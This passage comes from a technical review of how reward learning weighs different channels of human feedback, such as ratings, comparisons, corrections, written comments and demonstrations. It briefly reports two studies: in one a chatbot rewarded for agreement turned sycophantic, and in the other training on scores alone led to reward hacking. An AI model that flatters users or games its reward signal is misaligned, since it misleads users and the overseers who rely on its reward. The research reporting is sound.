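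weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20. After four ratings, the error variance of a rater's estimated offset is 400/4, or 100, which equals the variance between raters. The estimate therefore gets a weight of 50%, and a rater who seems 12 points harsher than average gets a correction of 6 points. After 36 ratings, the weight is 90% and the correction is 10.8 points.

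Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM, who scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. It predicted their other ratings with a typical error of 23.3 points, 8.6% lower than the 25.5 from a single scale shared by everyone. Fitting each rater separately gave an error of 23.7. The offsets produced most of the improvement. Partial pooling made predictions slightly worse with three ratings per person and began to help at five.

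The corrections left the accuracy of predicted rankings at 68.3%, as one would expect, because shifting or stretching a rater's scale doesn't change which response they put first. On MultiPref, where people compare responses instead of scoring them, the corrections reduced error by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. The method therefore seems useful for ratings and nearly useless for comparisons. Corrected scores can still change what a model learns. When Raj used them to relabel pairs and retrain Mistral 7B, accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 12.9 points.

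PEBS corrects a bias without reducing anyone's influence, so it complements reliability scores. Its formula would also work for the scores themselves. An annotator with only three labels would start near the average reliability and would need more evidence to receive a score of 0.3.

### A β for each response

A single reliability figure per person is too crude if people are sound on some questions and easily misled on others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe models in which β varies with the type of question or with the annotator's background. The formula that Horter and colleagues use to set β for each choice depends on D, their AI judge's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a bias:

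β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

β equals one half when D is at the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The bias estimate applies to the chosen answer, not the question, so a person who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps a high β.

Agreement would have failed as a guide to reliability in this experiment, because three-quarters of the simulated labels favoured the biased answer. The model gave the sound answer 42% of the time before training, about 2% after training with any fixed β, and 68% after training with the varying β. The judge supplied information that agreement could not, and the method worked only where the judge was accurate. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80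 percentage points higher with the varying β than with a fixed one. For the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most one point.

### From people to channels

RE-PO, the confusion matrices and PEBS all estimate how reliable people are. To do the same for channels, a designer would need to have the same items judged through several channels and convert every judgement to the same form. For the robot's routes, that form could be a choice between two routes. A comparison gives this choice directly, two ratings imply it, and a demonstration implies that the owner prefers the demonstrated route to each one they passed over. The designer could then treat each channel as a source and calculate how often the channels agree.

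With only two channels, the agreement rate isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. An agreement rate of 66% fits accuracies of 90% and 70%, but it fits 82% and 75% equally well. Experiments that collect only ratings and comparisons of the same items, such as those by Bansal and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, therefore can't show from agreement alone which channel is more accurate.

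The extra source can be a model. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a version of Dawid–Skene that adds a classifier's predictions as one more annotator, and a reward model could fill the same role. But a reward model trained on the comparison channel will tend to repeat that channel's errors. It would then agree with the channel too often, as observer C agreed with B, and inflate the channel's score.

When one person gives feedback through several channels, as the HelpSteer2 annotators did, the same errors can appear in each channel and make them agree. Using different people for each channel avoids this, but it doesn't remove errors that most people share. If confident wording hides factual mistakes from most people, ratings and comparisons will agree on the wrong answer, and corrections from someone who checks the facts will look unreliable because they disagree with both.

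A channel's accuracy can vary with the kind of question, so a designer would also need to estimate a separate accuracy for each kind, using enough overlapping judgements on each. Presses of a stop button would be especially hard to include, because a person usually presses the button once, during one run, with no matching judgement from another channel.

### Mistake or minority view?

All of these methods treat disagreement with the consensus as a sign of error, but it may instead show that a person wants something different. Suppose ten residents compare pairs of robot deliveries. Eight of them walk and two use wheelchairs. Nobody makes a mistake, but the groups prefer different deliveries in half of the pairs because the robot's parking place suits one group and blocks the other. Dawid–Skene would give the walkers an accuracy of 100% and the wheelchair users 50%, so the wheelchair users'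 answers would have a weight of zero. If the groups disagreed on 70% of pairs, the wheelchair users would score 30%, and the voting rule would count their answers as evidence for the opposite choice. More data would reduce the estimated uncertainty in these scores without correcting them.

Huang and colleagues reply that their "true preference" is a statistical summary of diverse opinions, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. That describes the output fairly, but a low score still doesn't establish unreliability. If the summary mostly reflects the majority, the score partly measures distance from it.

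A better approach is to model the groups separately. In *NUTMEG* (2025), each annotator either answers carelessly or gives the right answer for their own group, and the model estimates a separate truth for each group. As the groups disagreed more often, traditional models became worse at inferring the minority's answers but stayed accurate for the majority. The wheelchair users would no longer look unreliable, provided the designer recorded who used a wheelchair.

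That condition may be hard to meet. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained how PRISM raters used the scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in offsets. The groups that matter may not match any category in the records.

Agreement can sometimes reveal an unrecorded group. The two wheelchair users agree on every pair, whereas two people guessing at random would agree on about half. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) weights a crowd's comparisons without known answers and treats a minority that consistently differs from the majority as a possible group with other goals. However, two people who misread the instructions in the same way would produce the same pattern, so it shows that people's answers have a common cause but not whether that cause is a value or a mistake.

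Filtering out suspected spammers can also exclude genuine annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) argues that any definition of a spammer includes some annotators and leaves out others, and that genuine annotators can fail attention checks for innocent reasons. Partial pooling is gentler, but it can also work poorly for unusual raters. PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of PRISM raters, and it moves estimates for raters with few ratings furthest towards the average. Raj recommends auditing minority raters separately when their extreme views matter to the decision.

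Horter and colleagues face the objection in another form, since their method discounts people's actual choices in favour of those they would supposedly have made without the bias. They accept that this risks paternalism, but argue that they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments show that people reason badly. This defence is strong for the gambler's fallacy, which is an error in arithmetic, but it would be much weaker for a preference between two pieces of advice, where someone has to decide that the annotator's reasons are bad.

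### What behaviour alone can't show

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of data on a person's behavior is enough to separate their mistakes from their values. The paper models a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is the process that turns goals into actions, including the person's errors. An observer sees only the actions. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, many combinations of reward function and planner would fit equally well.

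Suppose the parcel robot's owner always drives the side street. The owner may like that route and choose well, dislike it and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and drive that way regardless. All three explanations predict every drive perfectly, but the robot should behave differently under each.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help identify the right one. If a short program can describe a sensible combination of goals and errors, then a program of almost the same length can describe the version with both reversed. Accounts in which the person wants to do exactly what they do, or wants nothing, are about as simple as any that fit. The sensible account is probably more complicated, because it has to specify how large each human bias is and when it appears, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more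 than what they will pay for wine. The argument that the sensible account is more complicated is informal, but the result about reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

People still often judge each other's mistakes and agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, which can't be learned from observation alone. The methods for weighting feedback rely on several of them. Making β positive means assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer, and Dawid–Skene assumes that most sources are better than chance. Without that second assumption, the three observers could equally have had accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40%. Calibration gives people a known goal in a practice task, but the designer still has to assume that they make the same kinds of error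 when they pursue their own goals.

Adding more channels doesn't avoid the problem, because writing a comment or correcting a route is behaviour too. When the owner writes "I took the ring path by mistake", the robot can learn from the sentence only if its designer assumes that people usually mean what they write.

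## How should corrections and written comments be weighed?

For corrections and written comments, the designer has to guess what else the person might have done or written, and that guess can change the channel's weight more than β does.

### Two ways to read a correction

Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a correction. The weaker interpretation is that the corrected path is better than the original, which makes the correction an ordinary comparison. The stronger one is that the person picked the best of all the pushes they could have given. Each possible push corresponds to a whole path, because the push moves the robot at one moment and a formula smoothly bends the rest of the path to fit.

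Suppose the parcel robot is about to pass a pram at a distance of half a metre, and the owner pushes it out to one metre. The designer thinks the owner's ideal distance is either one metre or two, with equal probability, and that the reward falls by 4 × (error in metres)². The owner could also have left the robot alone, or pushed it out to 1.5 or 2 metres. With β at 1, the result depends on the reading:

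| Reading of the push | Penalty for effort | Odds after the push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak: better than the original | none | 1.4 to 1 in favour of two metres |
| Strong: best available push | none | 43 to 1 in favour of one metre |
| Strong: best available push | 1 × (length of push)² | 11 to 1 in favour of one metre |
| Strong: best available push | 4 × (length of push)² | about even |

The weak reading favours two metres because the push gains five units of reward if the ideal is two metres and only one unit if the ideal is one metre. This reading doesn't account for the owner stopping at one metre. When the push improves the path under both reward functions, its probability under each is between a half and 1, so the weak reading can change the odds by at most a factor of two. The strong reading has no such limit. No value of β would make the first two rows favour the same distance.

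The last two rows add a penalty for the person's effort, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does in its model of pushes. If pushing is hard, an owner who wants two metres may well stop at one, so a push that stops at one metre is only weak evidence of which distance the owner wants. A designer who leaves out the penalty will wrongly conclude that this owner wanted one metre.

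The same choice arises when someone edits a chatbot's answer. Training on the edited and original answers as a pair uses the weak reading. Training the model to imitate the edited answer treats it as the best version, including every sentence the editor left alone. Since editors tend to stay close to the draft, as Toral found with translations, the weak reading is probably safer for long answers.

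### Pushes that no known feature explains

Both readings assume that the robot's score includes whatever the person cared about. Bobu and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't. Their robot arm carried a cup, and its score included the cup's height above the table but not its angle. When someone turned the cup upright, the push also changed its height a little. A robot with a fixed β wrongly treated this as evidence about the person's height preference, changed its estimate, and moved erratically.

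Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate β for every push. The robot first works out how the push changed the features it knows about. It then calculates the smallest push that would have made the same change, and compares the two:

β = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of separate directions in which the person could push, and λ is the penalty for effort. Suppose two people each push the arm with a strength of 5. One pushes almost straight down, so a push of 4.9 would have lowered the cup just as far. The other pushes mostly sideways, so a push of 1 would have been enough. β is about 24 times as high for the first push as for the second.

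To determine which values of β count as low, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. The recordings gave the typical range of β for pushes that a known feature explained and for pushes that none did. The robot uses these ranges to estimate the probability that a known feature explains a new push, and it scales its learning by roughly that probability, so a push that no known feature explains barely changes its estimate.

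Another 12 people then tested the method on four tasks, two where the robot's model included the feature they had to correct and two where it didn't. Each person used both the fixed β and the estimated one, without being told how either worked. The researchers showed participants the desired path beforehand, so the right answer was known.

When the robot's model lacked the feature, estimating β reduced regret (p = 0.001), and the robot's estimates shifted less (p = 0.0025). Participants also reported less unintended learning overall (p = 0.0046). When the model included the feature, estimating β made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991), but with so few participants, this can't rule out a small increase in regret.

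The robot avoided learning something false about the height, but it never learned to hold the cup upright because its score had no term for the angle. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when no feature explains a push, a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask, while one helping with a set task could ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring an unexplained push seems risky for the parcel robot. If the owner shoves it sideways because a child has run out behind it, its failure to explain the shove is a reason to slow down.

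A low β also doesn't distinguish a person who had a reason unknown to the robot from one who pushed clumsily. Both corrections deserve little weight, but the robot needs a new feature in the first case, while the person only needs to try again in the second. Sometimes the robot finds a wrong explanation instead. Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to demonstrations and asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot didn't know. Some of the paths happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was the reason. Such mistakes would be more common with a neural network as the reward model, since a flexible enough model can explain almost any single push. Only many varied corrections would expose them.

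### Where a comment can go wrong

A system can learn the wrong thing from a written comment because the writer is mistaken, the writer leaves something out, or the system misreads it. Suppose a parcel of glasses arrives broken and the owner writes to the delivery system, "Keep off the cobbles." The glasses may have broken in the van. The owner may have meant "when you're carrying glass" but left it out. Or the system may misread the sentence and avoid every paved street.

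The first two are errors by the person, and the third is a fault in the system. The designer can measure misreading by testing the system on comments whose meaning is known. If the system misreads the same phrase in the same way every time, the error is a bias.

People often make errors in writing because of what they assume their reader can see. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), people taught a learner by either demonstration or chat, and the researchers removed some visual information that teacher and learner would otherwise have shared. Demonstrators hardly changed their approach, but people who chatted changed their language a lot. Chat was more precise when it worked, but many people named the most valuable objects immediately and mentioned that others were worthless only later, if at all.

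*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that isolates errors in reading feedback. In each of 104 pairs, one person steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions such as "the light-blue squares are high valued" in 34%, and instructions about where the robot should have gone in only 6%.

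The researchers then built programs to infer the values from the messages. One program gives each message a sentiment score and works out what the message is about. It treats praise as referring to what the robot has just done, instructions as referring to the objects in the place they name, and descriptions as referring to the features they name. It then looks for values that would explain the sentiment. A second version also assumes that a bare mention such as "pink circles" is probably a recommendation, and that features nobody mentions are probably not worth collecting.

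The first version earned 30.6% of the highest possible score and the second earned 38.2%. Both used the same recorded messages, so the difference comes entirely from how the programs interpreted them. When 148 new people taught the programs live, the two versions earned 34.7% and 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, with some help from seeing their scores.

Sumers and colleagues used a single noise setting for all three kinds of error. They chose it by searching for a value that worked well, and it gives comments a lot of weight. Before any messages, the program's uncertainty about each feature has a variance of 25, while the noise in a message has a variance of 0.5. A description of one feature therefore gets a weight of 25/(25 + 0.5), or 98%. The message about light-blue squares had a sentiment score of 13, so it would move their estimated value from 0 to 12.7. This weight suits a game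 in which people can see the right answers, but it would be far too high for an owner's guess about why some glasses broke.

### Instructions and descriptions

An instruction and a description can express the same wish, but the description applies to more situations. The instruction "Take the side street" is good evidence about what the robot should do at this corner today. The description "I'd wait a minute and a half to avoid a close pass" gives the value of c, which the robot can use in any town.

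Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested whether people choose between the two forms accordingly. Participants acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. For each tourist, the guide chose one message from a menu, either an instruction to pick a particular mushroom or a description of how much a colour or pattern was worth. The guide could see the tourist's first patch of mushrooms and knew whether the tourist would go on to none, one or three other patches, which the guide could not see. The 99 guides who passed the checks sent 2,772 messages.

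Guides preferred instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. A program can use this preference to estimate how widely a message applies. If the guide gave an instruction, they were probably thinking only of the current patch.

A program that interpreted messages literally earned an average of 0.79 points per choice in other patches. One that inferred why a guide chose each message, including how many patches the guide had in mind, earned 0.94. Two programs that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91, so a wrong assumption about scope reduced the benefit. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) also models speakers as choosing words both to prompt the right action and to describe what they want.

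Most of the improvement came from instructions. Descriptions needed less interpretation, and guides often described a feature's value accurately when the model predicted they would exaggerate it to bring about better choices. This is some evidence for taking descriptions at face value. But the menus removed any error in reading, so free text would deserve less trust than these results suggest.

### Training language models on comments

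A designer can train a language model on a comment by having the model use the comment to revise its first answer, then training it on the revision. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trace this method to 2022 work by Scheurer and colleagues. The revision is a kind of correction, so the designer again has to choose between the weak and strong readings. It also adds a source of error, because the model may understand the comment and still revise its answer poorly.

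Another method is to turn the comment into a score. The crudest version sorts comments into types and gives each type a number. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, did this with users' replies to a mental health chatbot. In simulated conversations, rewarding agreement alone made the chatbot sycophantic, and users' messages became about three words shorter.

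Ye and Benton instead trained a reward model to reproduce an expert's written reviews. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.1, played the expert, reviewing each story and then scoring it out of 100. Ye and Benton compared reward models trained on the reviews with one trained only on the scores. They measured how much of the possible improvement each achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's own scores.

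Training achieved the full improvement with reviews and scores for 20,000 stories at the start and 10,000 more in each later round. With the same amount of data but only the scores, the system began reward hacking within 200 training steps in every round. The reward model's scores kept rising while the expert's fell. In a smaller experiment, reviews achieved about 80% of the improvement with or without scores, so the scores apparently added little once the reward model had the reviews.

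The reward model trained on scores also differed from the others in producing a number directly rather than writing out its reasoning first, which could explain part of the gap. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares these two forms at several sizes. Models that produce only a number were more accurate at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while models that write out a judgement improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Writing out a judgement therefore gave no accuracy advantage at the size Ye and Benton used, although it may still make a reward model harder to exploit. In the same paper, among reward models that write out judgements and start from the same base model, those trained with written human feedback did better than those trained only on whether they picked the right winner.

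A comment can also serve as a training signal without a score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put each comment before the response that had received it and trained a model to produce the response. After training, the user asks for an answer that would earn a comment such as "correct and clear". The model learns what the comments mean. On one set of maths problems, it got 68.5% right when asked for answers that would earn praise and 17.1% when asked for answers that would earn harsh criticism.

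This lets the designer put off deciding whether "redundant but correct" is worth more than "compact but full of typos" until choosing which comment to request. In a further stage of training, the model learned from fresh comments on its own answers. When it was asked for concise answers, short ones earned approving comments, which made the next answers shorter still, until training became unstable. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

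They also compared this method with standard reinforcement learning on scores from the same source, GPT-5-nano. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0% before training to 38.7% with comments and 38.4% with scores. In a separate test, replacing reviewer-style comments with the vaguer kind that ordinary users write lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Comments were therefore about as useful as scores here, even though maths answers are either right or wrong, which should suit scores. Ye and Benton found a large advantage for reviews on short stories, where a single number leaves out much more.

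### When a comment contradicts a rating

Suppose a customer gives a delivery five stars and writes, "It nearly hit my dog." The rating covers the whole delivery and the comment covers one part of it, so both could be accurate. A designer who uses only one, or averages the two, would lose information.

A probability model can use both the rating and the comment. Suppose the delivery's value to the customer is the sum of two parts, promptness and safety, and the designer's initial estimate of each part is 0 with a variance of 1. The rating implies a total of +2, and the comment implies −1 for safety. Both the rating and the comment have a noise variance of 0.5 unless the table gives another figure.

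| Feedback used | Promptness | Safety | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating only | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Rating and comment | +1.5 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Rating and a more reliable comment (variance 0.1) | +1.8 | −0.7 | +1.1 |

The comment lowers the estimate for safety and raises the estimate for promptness, because something other than safety must explain the five stars. It has much less effect on the total. A comment should therefore usually outweigh a rating on the feature it names, while the rating should keep most of its influence on the total.

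A rating and a comment sometimes contradict each other, such as five stars with "Terrible, never again." The comment should usually override the rating here, because the customer may have misread the scale, and a person is less likely to write a whole sentence by accident than to press the wrong star. With "Great job, it only hit two people" and one star, the rating is a useful check on a system that has missed the sarcasm. Comments deserve more weight when the system is better at understanding them. The programs that Sumers and colleagues built in 2020 relied on word lists and simple patterns, so their reading errors are weak evidence of how well a current language model would do.

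The experiments on language models don't settle how often a comment should take precedence over a rating. Ye and Benton's result suggests that a rating adds little to a detailed review, but their expert wrote the review first and based the score on it. GPT-5-nano did the same in Luo and colleagues' work. By contrast, a person who taps a star rating and then types a complaint may be reacting to two different things.

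A designer could test this by giving people a known goal, as in the mushroom experiment, and asking them to rate and comment on each attempt. Where the rating and the comment disagree, the designer could check which is usually closer to the goal, and whether the answer changes when another person, rather than the system, reads the comments.

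## How are channels mixed by hand, and what do the weights assume?

Designers usually mix channels by hand, without measuring which one is closer to the goal. They train on one channel and then another, multiply each channel's errors by a fixed number, or draw training examples from one channel more often. They may also convert all the feedback to comparisons, or train a separate reward model on each channel and average the results. Each method implies how far to trust the channels, even though none requires an estimate of their reliability.

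### The noise behind a loss weight

Training adjusts a reward model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly the model fits the feedback. For a rating, the loss is usually the squared difference between the rating and the predicted reward. For a comparison, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice under the Bradley–Terry model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses both formulas. To train one model on both channels, a designer multiplies each loss by its loss weight and adds the results.

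The comparison loss comes from a probability model with β at 1. Squared error also comes from a probability model. If a rating equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise, then:

−log(likelihood of the rating) = (rating − reward)² / (2 × noise²) + a constant

Giving squared error a weight of w has the same effect as assuming noise with a standard deviation of 1/√(2w). A weight of 1 implies a standard deviation of 0.71 points, and a rater that precise would be off by two points or more only about once in 200 ratings.

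| Loss weight on ratings | Implied noise in one rating | Pull of a two-point miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 points | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 point | 2 |
| 1/8 | 2 points | 0.5 |
| 1/32 | 4 points | 0.125 |

The pull is how fast the loss changes with the predicted reward. For a comparison, it equals 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the person's choice, so it is 0.5 when the model scores the two options equally and never exceeds 1. At a weight of 1, a rating that is two points off has a pull of 4, as much as four comparisons that the model gets completely wrong. A rating's pull has no upper limit, so if someone carelessly gives a 1 to a response worth 9, the pull is 16.

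Whether a weight of 1 is too high for ratings depends on the data. The repeated ratings on a five-point scale in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* imply a noise of about 0.4 points and a loss weight of 3. On PRISM's 100-point scale, treating all of Raj's remaining 23.3-point prediction error as noise gives a weight of about 0.0009. The first weight is more than 3,000 times the second, mostly because PRISM's scale is longer.

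Rescaling the ratings can therefore change which option the model ranks higher. Suppose people rate delivery A at 7 and delivery B at 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, but choose B in six of ten comparisons. With both loss weights at 1, the best-fitting model predicts that 57% of people would choose A. If the designer first rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, as programmers often do for convenience, the model predicts 44% and ranks B higher. To undo the change, the designer would have to multiply the loss weight on ratings by 81 and the β for comparisons by nine.

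### Sampling rates

Drawing an example twice as often has roughly the same effect as doubling its loss weight. Suppose a designer has 9,000 comparisons and 1,000 ratings, and fills half of every training batch with ratings to balance the two channels. Each rating then appears nine times as often as each comparison. With a loss weight of 1, the implied noise in the ratings falls from 0.71 points to 0.24, as if nine people had independently given each response the same score.

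Wang and colleagues used this equivalence in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators said whether the winning response was slightly better, better or much better, and the researchers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. They note that this is like sampling the clearer pairs more often. They also tried using preference strength to set a margin of 1, 2 or 3 by which the winner's reward had to exceed the loser's. The multiplier produced a more accurate reward model than the margin, which did no better than ignoring preference strength.

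The multiplier amounts to trusting a "much better" three times as much as a "slightly better". Under the log(p/(1 − p)) voting rule, the reliability figures from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (about 85% for clear preferences and 71% for slight ones) would justify a ratio of about two to one. The samples were small, but the figures do support giving stronger preferences more weight.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

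With an exact probability model, the order of training makes no difference, because multiplying the same likelihoods in any order gives the same posterior. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, still recommend collecting demonstrations first, because a program that has seen a demonstration can ask better comparison questions. In their simulations, this order gave a small but consistent advantage over asking the questions first.

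The researchers set β, the trust placed in each channel, by hand. They used 0.02 for demonstrations and, implicitly, 1 for comparisons. If each demonstration were a two-way choice, it would take 50 of them to offset one comparison. But a demonstration bears on every feature of the reward at once, while a comparison supplies at most one bit of information. Across three simulated tasks, one demonstration and ten comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone. The researchers raised the demonstration's β to 0.2 in another experiment, where the demonstration was free of human error.

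In a task with a simulated robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, although still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so adding more made the program more confident in the wrong reward function. Their formula also treats the demonstrations as independent, although they may share the same fault.

The formula also leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, so it favours any reward function that scores the demonstrated path highly, even if that function scores other paths higher. For the parcel robot, a drive down the side street would always count in favour of a lower c, because a lower c reduces the penalty for its one close pass. Bıyık and colleagues limit the overall size of the reward weights, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A low β for demonstrations also reduces it.

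They also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a target, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the mixed training produced the better robot and said they would rather use it again. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, but participants didn't find the mixed training easier, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question.

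*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used neural networks to combine the same two channels in nine video games. An expert game tester supplied the demonstrations. Annotators then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. In most runs, a program with access to the real score made these comparisons instead of people.

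The policy began by imitating the expert and then trained on the learned reward. Throughout training, the loss also included a penalty whenever the policy failed to value the expert's action above every alternative by a margin of 1. This penalty had a loss weight of 1, which can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues had rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05, which they chose by experiment to keep training stable. At that scale, an alternative action would have to earn one standard deviation more reward at each of about 22 consecutive steps to gain one unit of value. Doubling the standard deviation would have halved the margin relative to the rewards, and so reduced the trust in the expert.

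The table gives average game scores for the six games in which both versions have published results.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

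Demonstrations were most valuable in games that are hard to explore. In two such games that the table omits, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. In Enduro, the trained policy could easily beat the expert, so continuing to imitate the expert held it back. Seaquest doesn't fit this pattern, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute its low scores to having removed the breaks between games, which they say kept the policy from learning to bring its submarine up for air.

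Phasing the penalty out during training raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so no single schedule suited every game. How much to trust the expert depended on how well the expert played compared with what the policy could eventually achieve, which a designer seldom knows in advance.

Both projects kept demonstrations and comparisons in separate phases. Mehta and Losey (2022) instead trained one reward model for a robot arm on three channels, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Mehta and Losey based their reward model on Jeon and colleagues' choice model.

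### Ratings first, comparisons second

When a designer trains a neural network in stages, the order matters because each stage partly overwrites the one before. If the network trains first on ratings and then on comparisons until it fits the comparisons perfectly, the ratings will have a lasting effect only where the comparisons provide no information. The length of the second stage and the size of its training steps therefore act as an implicit weight.

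Wang and colleagues tested staged training on a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons only, multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
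| Ratings, then comparisons ignoring strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well on their own, provided the comparisons included strength. Combining them helped only with the strength multiplier. Adding plain comparisons after the ratings lowered the score from 93.0 to 92.7. The best combination gained only 0.7 points over ratings alone, or roughly 20 of the test tasks, so chance could explain some of the gain.

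One would expect a small gain when the same people give both kinds of feedback in one sitting. Combining channels with more independent errors might produce a larger gain. The researchers also used training steps in the comparison stage that were half as large as when they trained on strength-weighted comparisons from scratch, and the smaller steps helped preserve what the model had learned from the ratings.

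Smaller models gave very different results. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used the same two datasets to train reward models from 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Training on ratings worked much better for nearly all of them.

| Starting model | Ratings | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 88.1 | 72.3 |
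| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.7 | 56.9 |
| Phi-3 small, 7 billion | 72.4 | 74.1 |

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger models, but Gemma 2, their strongest model in the ratings column, has a larger gap than Llama 3.1.

Several features of the experiment favoured ratings. The researchers ignored how strongly each comparison favoured one response, and they trained for one pass on the comparisons but two on the ratings. The comparison dataset also leaves out pairs with no clear winner, which the ratings cover. Each response had ratings on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, so the researchers had to merge five predicted scores into one. They chose the weights that best reproduced a held-out set of comparisons, which means their "ratings" models had learned something from comparisons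 too.

Missing information about preference strength can't explain the 14.5-point gap for Llama 3.1, because plain comparisons trailed ratings by only 1.5 points in the 70-billion-parameter experiment. Some of the comparison-trained models scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, which seems more likely to reflect a training method that works poorly for small models than unreliable comparisons. Ratings may therefore be the safer channel to start with when both the dataset and the model are small.

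RewardBench scores are already so high that the benchmark can hardly separate good recipes from slightly better ones. Wang and colleagues' best version, which added a final adjustment to the trained network, led the public ranking in October 2024 with 94.1. Ahrabian and colleagues found that even their small ratings-trained models mostly scored between 90 and 95 on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions. All the starting models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available, so neither result shows which channel would do better today.

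### Turning everything into comparisons

Converting every channel to comparisons avoids mismatched scales, because every piece of feedback then has the same loss formula. But it usually treats converted comparisons as if they were as reliable as real ones.

Ibarz and colleagues converted demonstrations this way. They paired each early clip of the policy's play with a random clip from the expert and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. This produced 1,000 comparisons alongside 500 from the annotator, so two-thirds of the initial training data came from the expert. By the end of training the annotator had supplied 6,800 comparisons, and the expert's share had dropped to 13%. The method therefore phased out the expert data as annotations accumulated, although nobody had chosen the rate for that purpose.

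The automatic labels raised scores in the three games that are hardest to explore but lowered them in Breakout. The best strategy in Breakout is to tunnel behind the wall of bricks, which the expert never did, so a label that ranked the expert's clip higher would often have been wrong.

Ibarz and colleagues gave the reward model some protection against wrong labels by assuming that 10% of all answers were random, which means that 5% would be wrong. Their human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of cases, so the assumption was reasonable for people, if slightly generous. It also limits how much a surprising answer can change the model. If the model scores one clip five units higher and the label favours the other, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.11, compared with 0.99 without the assumption.

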